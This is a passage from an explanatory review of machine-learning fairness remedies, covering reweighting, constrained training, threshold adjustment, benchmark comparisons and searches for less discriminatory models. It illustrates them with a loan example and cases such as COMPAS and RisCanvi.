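In the second step, the learner can use any training method that accepts weights. Suppose the net penalty in the loan example is one correct decision for each percentage point by which group A's true positive rate exceeds group B's. Approving one more good borrower in group B raises that group's rate by 1/360, or 0.28 points, so good borrowers in group B get a weight of 1.28. Approving one more in group A widens the gap by 0.19 points, so good borrowers in group A get a weight of 0.81. Defaulters keep a weight of 1. If the penalty were above 5.4 correct decisions per point, the weight of group A's good borrowers would become negative, and the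 algorithm would relabel them as defaulters with a positive weight. Agarwal and colleagues note that Kamiran and Calders's weights are among those that penalties for equalized odds can produce, so reweighting amounts to guessing the penalties once without checking the resulting gap.

### Why the result is a random mix

Suppose the lender wants no gap at all in true positive rates and the model may use group membership. The two penalties start equal and cancel out, so the learner uses the usual threshold of 0.5 for everyone, and the gap is 39 points. The algorithm therefore raises the penalty on group A's advantage. The thresholds stay the same until this penalty passes 1.8 correct decisions per point, which is the number lost for each point of the gap closed, as calculated earlier. The learner then switches to thresholds of 0.7 for group A and 0.3 for group B.

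This overshoots. Group A's true positive rate falls to 44 per cent and group B's rises to 72, a gap of 28 points in the other direction. The price-setter now lowers the net price, the learner goes back to 0.5 for everyone, and the cycle repeats. Neither model meets the constraint, but a mix of them does:

| | Share of the mix | True positive rate (A, B) | Correct decisions out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
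| Both groups at 0.5 | 5/12 | 78%, 39% | 1,420 |
| A at 0.7, B at 0.3 | 7/12 | 44%, 72% | 1,300 |
| Random mix | | 58%, 58% | 1,350 |

The mix makes 1,350 correct decisions, the most that any policy with equal true positive rates can make. More generally, Agarwal and colleagues prove that their algorithm comes within a chosen distance of the best possible mix on the training data. The maximum number of rounds grows with the inverse square of that distance, so halving the distance can take four times as many rounds. The proof assumes that the learner finds the best model for the given weights every time, but software for complex models can only approximate this.

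An applicant in group A who scores 0.6 has a five in twelve chance of a loan, which is as hard to justify to them as the random thresholds described earlier. To avoid random decisions, Agarwal and colleagues also offer a grid search, which tries a range of fixed penalties for unfairness, trains one model for each and keeps the best. In the loan example, the smallest gap it could reach would be 28 points unless the grid happened to include a penalty of exactly 1.8. There are usually many more intermediate choices with real models, and in their experiments the grid search only sometimes missed the lowest disparities on the training data. It also becomes impractical with more groups, because equalized odds with four groups would require searching over six penalties at once.

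### Faster methods and penalty terms

Training a complete model in every round of the game is slow. *FairGBM* (Cruz, Belém and colleagues, 2022) builds the game into gradient boosting, which is popular with financial firms and adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. FairGBM updates the penalties for violating the fairness constraints after each tree, so one training run is enough.

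An error rate changes only when someone's score crosses the threshold, so a small adjustment to a tree often has no effect on it and gives no indication of how to improve the tree. FairGBM therefore fits the trees using smooth substitutes for the error rates. For false positives, the substitute is log(1 + e^f) for each actual negative, where f is the person's score on an unlimited scale. It rises steadily as the score moves further toward the wrong answer. The weights on the fairness constraints are still updated using the real error rates. As with Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm, the theoretical guarantee covers only a random mix of models, in this case versions from different stages of training. Developers can instead use the finished model alone, which often performs about as well but has no guarantee.

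FairGBM also produces scores, whereas the exponentiated-gradient software returns only yes or no. Cruz and colleagues worked with a bank's data on applications to open accounts, about 1 per cent of which were fraudulent. The bank wanted to block no more than 5 per cent of honest customers. A developer can meet that limit by moving the threshold on a score, but not by adjusting yes-or-no answers. For the same reason, Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, left the exponentiated-gradient software out of their tests on public programmes that select a fixed number of the highest-risk cases.

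A penalty term is simpler still. The developer adds a multiple of the gap to the training loss and chooses the multiple in advance, which amounts to using the Lagrangian with a fixed multiplier. In the loan example, any penalty below 1.8 correct decisions per point would have no effect, and any penalty above it would overshoot. In *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) repeat an argument for using constraints instead, because the right penalty may differ from one dataset to the next, while a limit on the gap means the same thing for every dataset.

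For neural networks, however, a constraint gives less assurance than it seems to. Kliachkin and colleagues reviewed the available algorithms and found none with a guarantee that covers the general case, in which the network's loss has many low points and sharp corners and the algorithm estimates both loss and constraint from small samples. They limited the difference in average loss between groups, because it changes smoothly, but a network can have equal average losses in two groups and still make different kinds of error in each.

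### What each method requires

Every method in this section needs control over the training and group labels in the training data.

| Method | Group labels for new decisions | Computing time | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold adjustment | Yes | Almost none beyond the original training | Decisions, sometimes random |
| Reweighting | No | About the same as ordinary training | Scores |
| Worst-group training | No | Within 5% of ordinary training for the same number of passes through the data | Scores |
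| Exponentiated gradient | No | 21.7 times ordinary training | Yes or no, from a random mix |
| FairGBM | No | 2.1 times ordinary training | Scores |
| Penalty term | No | Several runs, to choose the penalty | Scores |

The figures for FairGBM and exponentiated gradient come from Cruz and colleagues, who trained 100 models with each method on census records of 1.6 million people. Ordinary boosting took 4.6 hours in total, FairGBM 9.9 and exponentiated gradient 99.4.

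Making decisions without group labels has its own drawbacks. Suppose the score is the lender's only input, the model cannot use the group, and the lender requires equal true positive rates. The most accurate rule then approves everyone who scores 0.4 and five in six of those who score 0.8, but refuses everyone who scores 0.6. The rule uses the score as a proxy for the group, because 33 per cent of group B's good borrowers score 0.4, compared with 15 per cent of group A's, while 17 per cent of group B's score 0.6, compared with 33 per cent of group A's. This rule makes 1,200 correct decisions, 150 fewer than a rule that uses the group openly. If the lender also required that a higher score never reduce an applicant's chances, the most accurate way to equalise the rates would be to refuse everybody.

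With more features, the model could infer the group in subtler ways, and the loss would probably be smaller. But a developer who uses constrained training to avoid treating groups differently should check whether the model has started treating them differently through proxies.

### Why a constraint can fail on new data

Constrained training picks a model whose gap is within the limit on the training records. The model may have passed partly by luck, since chance differences between the sample and the population can make a gap look smaller than it is. *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (2018) concludes that developers should expect slight violations of the limit on new data, even when the new people come from the same population.

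The possible excess on new data is usually larger for small groups. In Agarwal and colleagues' bounds, it usually shrinks with the square root of the number of people a constraint covers, which for equal opportunity is the number of actual positives in each group. A lender with 36 good borrowers from group B in its records, instead of 360, would have to allow for about three times the excess from that group.

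*Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2018) reports results on a business-records task with 16 regional constraints, some of which covered very little data. The models exceeded the limits by at most 0.095 on the training data and by 0.075 to 0.19 on the test data. On census income data, one constrained model had a much smaller violation in training than the unconstrained model, but it was no better on either fairness or error on the test data. Results on the largest datasets were much more consistent.

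Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, measured how much the gap in predictions between men and women grew from training to test data on the COMPAS records. It grew for ordinary training and for all three penalty methods they tried, most noticeably when there were few training records. Some of the penalties doubled the growth. They also derived an upper bound on it that, other things being equal, is proportional to

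1 / (n₀ + 2) + 1 / (n₁ + 2)

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of training records in the two groups. For 2,000 records, the sum is about five times as large when the groups number 1,900 and 100 as when they are equal.

An equalized-odds constraint may have no effect on a network that fits every training example. The network makes no errors on the training data, so its error rates there are equal in every group and the penalty for violating the constraint never rises. Sagawa and colleagues' networks correctly classified at least 99.9 per cent of the training photographs in every group, yet misclassified most of the test photographs from the worst-served group.

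The most direct remedy is to train the model on some of the records and use only the rest to set the penalties for breaking the fairness limit. *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers* proposes this division, which stops the model from meeting the limit by memorising the records used to check it. The held-out records can still be too few for a small group, and they gradually become less independent as more models are checked against them. *FIFA* (2022) found that both large and small models can meet a fairness limit on training records but miss it on new ones. It proposes adjusting the margins, the distances between training examples and the decision boundary.

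New applicants may also differ from past ones, and a held-out sample of old records can't reveal this. To prepare for such changes, *Ensuring Fairness Beyond the Training Data* (2020) trains models to stay within the limit under a range of reweighted versions of the training data. Its models were about as fair on test data as those from existing methods, but somewhat less accurate.

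## Benchmark experiments comparing the remedies

In theory, adjusting thresholds loses the least accuracy when a model's scores are close to the true probabilities. A lender cannot determine from theory alone whether its own scores are close enough, or whether reweighting or constrained training would do better with imperfect scores. Researchers have therefore compared the remedies on public datasets. Early comparisons showed no clear winner. Cruz and Hardt then corrected two flaws in the usual comparison method and found that adjusting the thresholds of the most accurate model matched or beat every other approach they tried.

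### Comparisons without a winner

Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018), in *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, tested four fairness algorithms on five datasets, including census incomes, German credit records and the COMPAS data. They split each dataset at random into training and test records ten times. No algorithm was both fairer and more accurate than the others on every dataset, and the results for a single algorithm varied widely from one split to the next. Small samples explain part of this variation, since one dataset covered only 118 firefighters, but the results also varied on about 30,000 census records. With one kind of model, one algorithm was consistently more accurate when the data coded race as two groups instead of several.

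Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, tested 17 bias mitigation methods on eight tasks with seven kinds of model, repeating each combination 50 times. Accuracy fell by a statistically significant amount in 66 per cent of the combinations. The gaps between groups narrowed significantly in only 46 per cent, averaged over four measures of fairness.

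Chen, Zhang and colleagues also compared each method with a crude remedy that replaces a random share of the model's predictions with the most common outcome. This narrows the gaps between groups because more people get the same prediction, but it makes the model less useful. A worthwhile method should lose less performance for the same narrowing. Kamiran and Calders's reweighting did so, or improved both fairness and performance, in 77 per cent of runs, more often than any other method. Across all the methods, a quarter of runs made both fairness and performance worse. No method had the best trade-off in more than 30 per cent of scenarios, so the researchers advise developers to choose a method for each application.

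### Unprocessing

Cruz and Hardt argue that two errors have distorted comparisons with threshold adjustment. First, the methods being compared usually leave different gaps between groups. Constrained training tends to leave a small gap, while standard software for adjusting thresholds removes it entirely, which lowers accuracy more. Second, the methods start from different models, so one may look better only because its underlying model predicts better.

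The linear programme described earlier finds the best thresholds for any permitted gap, so the remedies can be compared at the same gap. Cruz and Hardt introduced a step they call unprocessing to deal with the different starting models. They take a model trained to be fair and reset each group's threshold to maximise accuracy, ignoring the gap, which recovers the unconstrained model behind the fair one.

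Suppose a rival method produces a model for the lender with equal true positive rates and 1,370 correct decisions out of 2,000. The lender can get only 1,350 by adjusting the thresholds on its own model. The rival method's figures are invented.

| | No limit on the gap | Equal true positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Lender's model, best thresholds | 1,420 | 1,350 |
| Rival model, as trained | | 1,370 |
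| Rival model's scores, best thresholds | 1,445 | 1,375 |

After unprocessing, the rival model makes 1,445 correct decisions, 25 more than the lender's model. Its advantage comes from better scores, not from training under a constraint, so the lender should use those scores and set the thresholds itself.

### Results from 11,000 models

Five of the six datasets came from a 2018 US census survey and had between 0.6 and 2.3 million records each. The tasks were to predict income, commuting time, public health insurance, a change of address and employment. The sixth dataset had about 49,000 records on the use of medical services. Cruz and Hardt ran each census task twice, first with the four largest racial groups and then with only the two largest. Together with the medical dataset, this made 11 comparisons.

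The experiments used four ordinary kinds of model, alone and combined with five fairness methods. Two of these methods alter the features to hide group membership or remove the features' correlation with it. The other three are exponentiated gradient, grid search and FairGBM. Some combinations were impossible, which left 20.

In each comparison, the researchers picked the most accurate of the 1,000 unprocessed models and adjusted its thresholds for a range of permitted gaps. On separate test records, this model matched or beat all the others at every gap, within the margin of error. That margin is narrow for the census tasks, which have more than 100,000 test records, so chance typically moves measured accuracy by a quarter of a percentage point or less. The medical results were much less precise.

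Part of this result was bound to happen, because resetting the thresholds on a model's own scores can hardly do worse than the model itself when leaving them alone is one of the options. The open question was whether a single model's scores would be enough. A slightly less accurate model might have lost less accuracy once the developer required equal error rates, as in the artificial examples from Woodworth and colleagues. Cruz and Hardt found no such case. When they unprocessed the constrained models for the income task, the models had about the same accuracy and gaps as ordinary ones, so the constraint had apparently changed the decisions far more than the information in the scores.

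Fairness methods combined with boosted trees still produced the most accurate model on three of the five census tasks with four groups. Extra computing may be one reason, since grid search, which produced one of the three models, takes at least ten times as long as ordinary boosting. Chance may be another, because the best score among 1,000 models on held-out records is usually partly luck.

The comparison among the other methods is more relevant to a lender that cannot use each applicant's group when making decisions. With boosted trees, exponentiated gradient and FairGBM had the best trade-offs, while the two methods that alter the features did poorly. The experiment also covered only equalized odds, tabular data and methods with usable open-source code. It did not include Kamiran and Calders's reweighting, although exponentiated gradient and grid search both look for good weights of a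 similar kind.

### Measured costs in accuracy

Cruz and Hardt plot the accuracy lost at each equalized-odds gap and give few numbers in the text. Their most accurate models correctly predicted commuting time for 71.3 per cent of people, changes of address for 77.0 per cent, health insurance for 80.8 per cent and employment for 83.1 per cent. On income, the most accurate model had a gap of 38 points with four racial groups and 16 points with two.

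Jiang and Dobriban measured the loss of accuracy on the same income task, with five groups and a small neural network as the starting model. They compared their own method, which can limit several gaps between groups at once, with an earlier threshold-based method from Xian and Zhao that limits only gaps in error rates. The table gives averages over 50 runs. The false omission rate is the share of people marked negative who turn out to be positive.

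| Gaps limited | Accuracy | Selection rate gap | True positive rate gap | False positive rate gap | Precision gap | False omission rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 25 | 24 | 9 | 23 | 8 |
| True and false positive rates, to 5 points | 78% | 12 | 6 | 6 | 33 | 14 |
| Those two, selection rate and precision, to 5 points | 69% | 5 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 23 |
| True positive rate, precision and false omission rate, to 10 points | 57% | 48 | 11 | 57 | 11 | 11 |

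Making error rates nearly equal lowered accuracy by only one point on both the income task and COMPAS, where it fell from 68 to 67 per cent. But the precision gap on the income task grew from 23 to 33 points, as the arithmetic linking precision to error rates would suggest. Limiting the gaps in precision and selection rates as well lowered accuracy on that task by another nine points, to 69 per cent. Jiang and Dobriban also used the true outcomes to calculate the best rule for the test records, and it too was only 69 per cent accurate, so a better method using the same scores would not have avoided this loss.

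The last row shows how poorly some combinations of conditions work. When the researchers tried to include the false omission rate with a limit of 5 points, they often found no rule that met all the conditions, so they dropped two conditions and doubled the limit. Accuracy still fell to 57 per cent, and the gap in false positive rates grew to 57 points.

They also report that their method intervened in only 3 per cent of decisions on the income task with four limits. This figure counts only interventions made after the method had already moved the thresholds. At least a tenth of the original decisions must have changed, because accuracy fell by ten points.

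### Which earlier conclusions still hold

Friedler and colleagues were right that none of their four algorithms dominated, but they did not test threshold adjustment. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested a weak form of it, using software that discarded a model's scores and randomly flipped some of its yes-or-no answers. This had the second-best average rank of the 17 methods for closing gaps in error rates, but the best overall trade-off in only 4 per cent of scenarios. Threshold adjustment probably did poorly in such comparisons more because of this software than because of the idea itself.

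Cruz and Hardt's results therefore overturn the advice to search for a different method for each application, at least for a developer who wants equal error rates, has tabular data and may use the group in decisions. The finding that results are unstable still holds, since constrained models in their own experiment varied widely in how far they met the constraint. A method can also still improve one measure of fairness and worsen another, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues found and the income figures above confirm.

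Lamba and colleagues had already reached a similar conclusion about thresholds after studying four practical problems. The models were used to select 500 people in a Kansas county for mental health outreach, 500 buildings in San Jose for safety inspections, 10,000 pupils in El Salvador for help to stay in school, and 1,000 school fundraising projects for support. The most accurate models had true positive rates that differed between groups by 30 to 100 per cent.

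Separate thresholds removed most of these disparities with almost no loss of precision. The other remedies were unreliable. Removing the sensitive attribute made the mental health model slightly less fair, and six ways of resampling the training data failed to produce fair results for mental health or housing. Constrained training narrowed the disparity slightly in three cases and widened it in the fourth, probably because the algorithm equalises errors at its own threshold rather than at the cut-off for the top 500 or 10,000. Picking a fairer model from those already trained removed the disparity in fundraising but reduced precision by nearly half.

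Lamba and colleagues also tried selecting a different model for each group. This worked well when they combined the models using separate thresholds, but in initial tests with a single threshold it improved neither fairness nor accuracy. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from the separate thresholds.

Their finding that equality required almost no loss of precision may not apply elsewhere. When places are scarce, many different lists of 500 people can be about equally precise, so swapping people near the cut-off barely lowers precision if those in both groups have similar risks. In the earlier example with money for 800 loans, the risks differ, and equalising true positive rates lowers precision from 70 to 66 per cent.

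### When adjusted thresholds seem to backfire

Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied the widely used program ThresholdOptimizer in eight evaluations covering criminal justice, income, law school, two kinds of lending, health, education and a benchmark collection. Each evaluation used two or three models, giving 21 cases in total. The main test was whether a demographic parity constraint narrowed the gap in selection rates. The constraint narrowed the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where it started above 20 points, and widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where it started below 5 points.

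All five failures in 14 disappeared when Narla changed how the experiment measured the gap or set the thresholds. If they had persisted, they would have been a serious warning about the method.

| Case | Gap before and after, as first measured | Check | Gap before and after, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 54.5, 71.4 | Only groups with 30 or more test records | 38.5, 18.7 |
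| COMPAS, random forest | 56.8, 71.4 | Same | 20.2, 16.3 |
| Census income, logistic regression | 30.1, 34.8 | Same | 30.1, 11.4 |
| Census income, boosted trees | 30.2, 37.3 | Same | 30.2, 7.8 |
| School maths results, random forest | 23.5, 36.3 | Thresholds set on held-out records | 23.5, 0.7 |

The original measure took the difference between the highest and lowest groups, however small those groups were. The COMPAS test records included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. The gap of 71.4 points in two of the cases equals five sevenths, so it almost certainly reflects decisions about these eight people. Leaving out the smallest groups removed only 8 of 1,235 test records, but without them the check cannot measure how the method treats those groups.

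The school result had a different cause. A random forest fits its training records almost perfectly, so thresholds chosen on those records work poorly on new ones. Choosing them on held-out records solved the problem here and for a random forest on medical data. But for the other two kinds of model on the same datasets, the held-out design gave smaller improvements than the original one. The school dataset has only 395 pupils, so the final gap of only 0.7 points may be partly luck.

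Both checks bring the experiment closer to Cruz and Hardt's design, which used only the largest racial groups and set thresholds on held-out data, so the apparent failures do not contradict their result. They do show that a developer who follows the software's documented examples, which set thresholds on the training data, could easily get a worse outcome than expected.

The evidence that the method harms models that are already nearly fair is much weaker. One of the three harmful cases was a change from 1.8 to 1.9 points. The other two came from a single farm-loan dataset, where the groups were types of business. Much of the change in that dataset may have occurred because the software chose thresholds to maximise balanced accuracy, which gives defaulters and repayers equal weight however rare either is. With boosted trees, the share of businesses predicted to default rose from about 2 per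 cent to between 16 and 19 per cent, which leaves room for larger gaps in percentage points. The ratio between partnerships and corporations moved closer to equality, from 0.65 to 1.04.

The same change of objective affects the accuracy losses in Narla's experiment, which reached 16 points on the law school data. The experiment did not include a model with thresholds set for balanced accuracy and no fairness constraint, so we cannot tell how much of the loss the constraint caused. Unprocessing with balanced accuracy as the target would separate the constraint's effect from that of the changed objective.

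Narla worked alone as an independent researcher, but the code and data are public, so others can check the calculations. The small number of datasets is a bigger weakness. Two of the eight evaluations use the same law school records. The 14 cases with large gaps come from only four independent datasets, and the four nearly fair cases come from two. If the method were equally likely to help or harm, it would still do harm in at least three of four independent cases about 31 per cent of the time. The study is good evidence that developers should check the groups and data behind a reported gap, but its proposed cut-offs of 5 and 20 points need testing on more datasets.

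### Levelling down in the experiments

A curve of accuracy against the gap can hide levelling down, as the loan example showed. Mittelstadt and colleagues expect levelling down whenever developers maximise accuracy while enforcing equality. The two broad exceptions are when the search for the best model fails and when the model is too simple to treat the groups differently.

In an extreme case from Narla's consumer lending results, boosted trees predicted default for borrowers in the lowest income quarter 2.8 times as often as for those in the highest before the adjustment. Afterwards the ratio was 0.97, close to parity, but the share of borrowers predicted to default had risen from under 4 per cent to about 40 per cent in every income group, twice the actual default rate. A lender that refused everyone predicted to default would have treated the groups equally by turning away far more people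 in each. The switch to balanced accuracy probably explains much of the rise, which an auditor who looked only at the ratio would have missed.

*Cascaded Debiasing* (2022) studied combinations of remedies from the AIF360 toolkit. A later thesis, *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (2023), summarises the results for 60 combinations on four datasets. Combining remedies generally increased fairness and reduced accuracy compared with using one. The remedies could also make groups worse off, particularly the privileged group. The thesis calls for fairness measures that record the effect on each group as well as the difference between them.

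*Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022) reports that many fairness methods for deep image classifiers reduced performance for every group and narrowed the gap only because performance fell most for the best-served group. The original model served every group better, so the resulting model is not on the Pareto frontier, and its losses cannot be defended as helping one group at another's expense.

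### Images and text

Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text, and there is reason to doubt that their result would hold for either. They think threshold adjustment worked so well because boosted trees produce nearly optimal scores from data in tables. A large neural network that fits every training photograph may give poor probabilities for new ones, especially in groups with few examples, and moving a threshold cannot add information that the scores lack.

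Changing the training can help more in such cases, as worst-group training did with the celebrity photographs. But Sagawa and colleagues compared training methods, so their experiment does not show whether separate thresholds for men and women could have done as well.

In medical imaging, a model can use signs of a patient's race, sex or age as a shortcut in place of signs of disease. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023) examines this in radiology datasets from around the world and in other kinds of medical image. Removing the shortcuts narrowed the gaps between groups and maintained performance when the test images came from the same source as the training images, but the model did not necessarily remain fair in new settings, such as another hospital. The study therefore suggests that monitoring a model where doctors use it may be more valuable than a developer's assurance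 that it was fair when tested.

Removing demographic information can also be a medical mistake. Sex, for example, directly causes differences in breast cancer risk, so a model without it would lack information that doctors need.

Thresholds are also vulnerable to a change of setting because they depend on how scores are distributed. Lamba and colleagues dealt with changes over time by fixing the number of people selected from each group instead of the score cutoff. In their example, a programme with 100 places might reserve 75 for Black people and 25 for white people. This keeps the total constant when scores drift, but the true positive rates will stay equal only if the groups' needs change little.

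If a language model used as a classifier returns only "approve" or "refuse", the developer has no score to adjust and can only flip answers, as the software tested by Chen, Zhang and colleagues did. If the developer can obtain a probability for each answer, they can set a separate threshold for each group, but this will work well only if the probabilities are accurate in every group. The experiments on census data don't show whether a language model's probabilities are.

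### What benchmark datasets leave out

Many benchmark tasks don't correspond to real decisions. For example, no agency denies people a service because a model predicts that they earn less than $50,000. Researchers can count every error on this task because the census survey records each respondent's income, whereas a lender knows the outcomes only for the applicants it approved.

Some popular datasets also represent current practice poorly. Cruz and Hardt avoided the German credit data because it has only 1,000 records, dates from 1973 to 1975, and is coded in a way that makes it impossible to recover each person's sex reliably. They left out COMPAS because of problems in how the data were collected and labelled. Friedler and colleagues and Chen, Zhang and colleagues used both datasets. Better data are hard to find because organisations rarely release the records or code behind sensitive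 decisions. Chen, Zhang and colleagues wanted to test deployed software but could not obtain any.

A benchmark also evaluates only the model's predictions, not what happens after them. In the programmes that Lamba and colleagues studied, a model's list is meant to inform the people who decide whom to help, and they may follow it more closely for one group than for another. The help may also not work equally well for everyone. For example, a school could offer after-school tutoring to the same share of pupils who need it in each of two groups, and still help one group less because more of its pupils have jobs or look after relatives in the afternoon.

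## Searches for a fairer model of equal accuracy

The remedies described so far change how a developer trains a model or turns its scores into decisions. A developer can also train many models the usual way, discard the clearly less accurate ones, and pick the fairest of the rest. This search relies on model multiplicity, since it can succeed only if models with about the same accuracy treat the groups differently.

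### Why the top scorer's gap is partly luck

In the loan example, no rule that uses the scores makes more correct decisions than the single threshold of 0.5, but many come close. Suppose the lender would accept any rule within one percentage point of the best, a loss of up to 20 correct decisions out of 2,000. One such rule approves everyone the single threshold approves, plus 100 of the group B applicants who score 0.4, and the gap in true positive rates narrows from 39 to 28 points. Another follows the single threshold but refuses the 100 group B applicants who score 0.6, and the gap widens to 56 points. Both rules make 1,400 correct decisions, so a lender that looks only at accuracy has no reason to prefer one over the other.

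Chance can decide which of several similarly accurate models the lender gets. Training software makes random choices that depend on a starting number called the seed, and developers usually pick the training records at random too. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, measured how much these choices matter. They drew 45 samples of 3,000 records from each of three datasets, on income, employment and New York mortgages. On each sample, they trained 5,000 models with each of three ordinary learning methods. Among models of the same kind, the gap in selection rates between white people and everyone else often varied by about 20 percentage points, while accuracy almost always varied by less than five.

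Those figures are extremes among 225,000 models. Some of the variation comes from using 45 different samples, whereas a lender normally has one dataset. Lenders also tend to have far more than 3,000 records, and Hays and colleagues expect models to vary less when they are trained on more data.

An ordinary search reduces the gap less than the extremes suggest. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, repeatedly drew 100 models from a pool of 10,000 and chose the one with the smallest gap in selection rates on held-out records. On census income data, the chosen decision tree had a gap on fresh test records 4.5 percentage points smaller than the average of its 100 candidates. For random forests, which combine many trees, the reduction was 1.0 point when the training records varied and 0.6 points when only the random seed varied. The search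 also made the random forests slightly more useful to the firm and the decision trees slightly less useful. On the much smaller German credit dataset, where the gap was small to begin with, the search produced no reliable reduction.

### Fixing a tolerance and minimising the gap

A developer can also search directly instead of retraining and hoping. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, state the problem as

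minimise gap(h), subject to loss(h) ≤ (1 + δ) × loss(benchmark)

where h is a model, the benchmark is the model already in use or the best one found, and δ is the tolerance. With δ at 0.01, the new model's loss may be at most 1 per cent higher than the benchmark's. Constrained training does the reverse, limiting the gap and then minimising the loss. Coston and colleagues argue that their version suits many organisations better. A bank may find it hard to say what difference in risk scores between groups is acceptable, but it can easily say what default rate it can bear.

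Their algorithm adapts the repeated game of Agarwal and colleagues, so it also returns a random mix of models, which they reduce to at most two. In *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) object that a lender could not use such a mix, because a refused applicant could keep applying until a random draw led to approval.

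In *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) examine how much the best possible search could achieve. They treat every possible assignment of decisions to the people in a dataset as a model, start from the most accurate assignment and reverse decisions one at a time. As shown earlier, reversals near the threshold reduce accuracy least. To equalise selection rates, their algorithm reverses approvals in the favoured group and refusals in the other, starting with those that reduce accuracy least, until it closes the gap or reaches the permitted loss of accuracy.

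On the German credit data and a set of 184,308 health records, searching for a fairer model removed the whole gap in selection rates and reduced accuracy by less than half a percentage point. On census income data, removing the gap reduced accuracy by slightly more than two points. Models drawn at random from within the same accuracy tolerance were much less fair. With large datasets, they also tended to lose as much accuracy as the tolerance allowed, so a developer who relaxes the accuracy requirement without looking for fairness can expect to lose accuracy and gain little fairness.

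These results assume that the group is known at the time of decision. In each group, the search reverses the decisions that can be changed with the least loss of accuracy. This amounts to moving the group's threshold, so the fairest model in the search is the one that threshold adjustment would produce. An American lender could not openly use that model. Retraining many models and comparing them afterwards avoids this problem, because no model has to use the group, but the results are less dependable. On the German data, with a tolerance of two points, the fairest of about 40 random draws would have a gap 46 per cent smaller than the most accurate model's. On the health data, random draws from all possible assignments did little to reduce the gap, though draws from ordinary logistic regression models did better.

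### COMPAS and an Australian bank

Coston and colleagues used their method to ask whether the gaps in COMPAS scores were avoidable. They considered only logistic regression models that use a defendant's age and number of earlier offences and nothing else, and whose training loss was within 1 per cent of COMPAS's. Among these, they searched for the models with the smallest and largest gaps in average score between Black and white defendants, then measured the gaps on separate test records.

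| Defendants compared | Smallest gap | Largest gap | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.060 | 0.120 | 0.194 |
| Those who reoffended | 0.049 | 0.125 | 0.156 |
| Those who did not reoffend | 0.044 | 0.117 | 0.174 |

COMPAS had a larger gap on every measure than even the least fair of the comparable models. On this evidence, its maker could not easily argue that accuracy required a gap of that size. But no comparable model removed the gaps among people with the same outcome, which fits the impossibility theorems, since the groups' recorded base rates differ. The test also favours the alternatives, which learned from Broward County's own records. COMPAS draws on up to 137 features that the researchers could not see, so the models they searched may not have included anything like it.

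The same researchers tried to improve a credit model, using 7,414 personal loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. They compared applicants from disadvantaged regions with everyone else. The bank funded only 45 per cent of the applications, so they estimated the missing outcomes from funded cases with similar features. They found models with smaller gaps between the two groups and about the same AUC as the benchmark. When they evaluated the models on funded applicants alone, the gaps looked smaller than they were among all applicants.

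The second finding matters to any lender that audits only the loans it made. The first is weaker than it appears, because the researchers could not observe every applicant's outcome and tested the models on simulated defaults. About 2 per cent of funded loans, roughly 67, defaulted within the five months covered. The researchers built their simulation from a fifth of the applications, which would contain only about 13 defaults. The experiment shows that the method works when its assumptions hold, but it gives little evidence of how much this bank could have gained.

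### Proving that no fairer model exists

A search can miss a fairer model that exists. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun designed a method that can also prove that no better model exists among linear models, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a cut-off. It looks for the linear model with the smallest gap in false negative rates between groups, without raising the overall false negative or false positive rate. This condition is stricter than holding accuracy constant. A lender that made more bad loans but refused fewer good borrowers could keep the same accuracy and still lose money.

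Standard optimisation software then searches the possible combinations of weights, skipping regions where it can prove that no model would beat the best found so far. It reports the smallest gap it has found and a lower bound on the gap for any linear model. If the two are equal, the model found is provably the fairest available. If no model can satisfy the error limits, or the lower bound is barely below the existing gap, the lender has evidence that no useful linear alternative exists for that dataset.

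The 18 audits covered three datasets, two kinds of original model and three situations, such as a lender tightening its standards. In 14 of them, the software certified the result as the best possible, often within minutes. In one of the other four, it reached its one-hour limit after cutting the gap between people with short and long credit histories from 13.9 to 3.3 points. Both overall error rates also fell by about a point.

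Some of these gains are overstated, because the search fits the alternative to the same records it uses to compare the two models, whereas the original was trained on different ones. On the German credit data, the alternative to a logistic regression refused no good borrowers, while the original refused 36 per cent of them. The audit set held about 200 people and 56 features, so the alternative had almost certainly memorised some of the records. However, the reductions in the gap carried over to a third set of records in 15 of the 18 audits, which is more persuasive evidence.

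### A prison risk tool in Catalonia

Prison staff in Catalonia have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to help assess whether inmates will reoffend, and these assessments inform decisions on parole and conditions of imprisonment. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, turned the legal definition of reoffending into a program that labelled 17,542 releases, about 17 times as many as in RisCanvi's training data. They trained a simple points-based model on the earlier releases. They then looked for the model with the smallest gap in error rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality, considering only models whose training error was within one percentage point of the first model's. Among 1,881 people released in 2019, the chosen model's largest gap was 5 points, compared with 15 for RisCanvi.

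The search itself accounts for little of that reduction. The table gives the results for the 2019 releases. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to people who reoffended and people who did not. In the last row, each inmate's risk is the lowest that any model in a pool from the search assigns.

| | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | False negative rate | Largest gap in false positive rates | Largest gap in false negative rates |
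|---|---|---|---|---|---|
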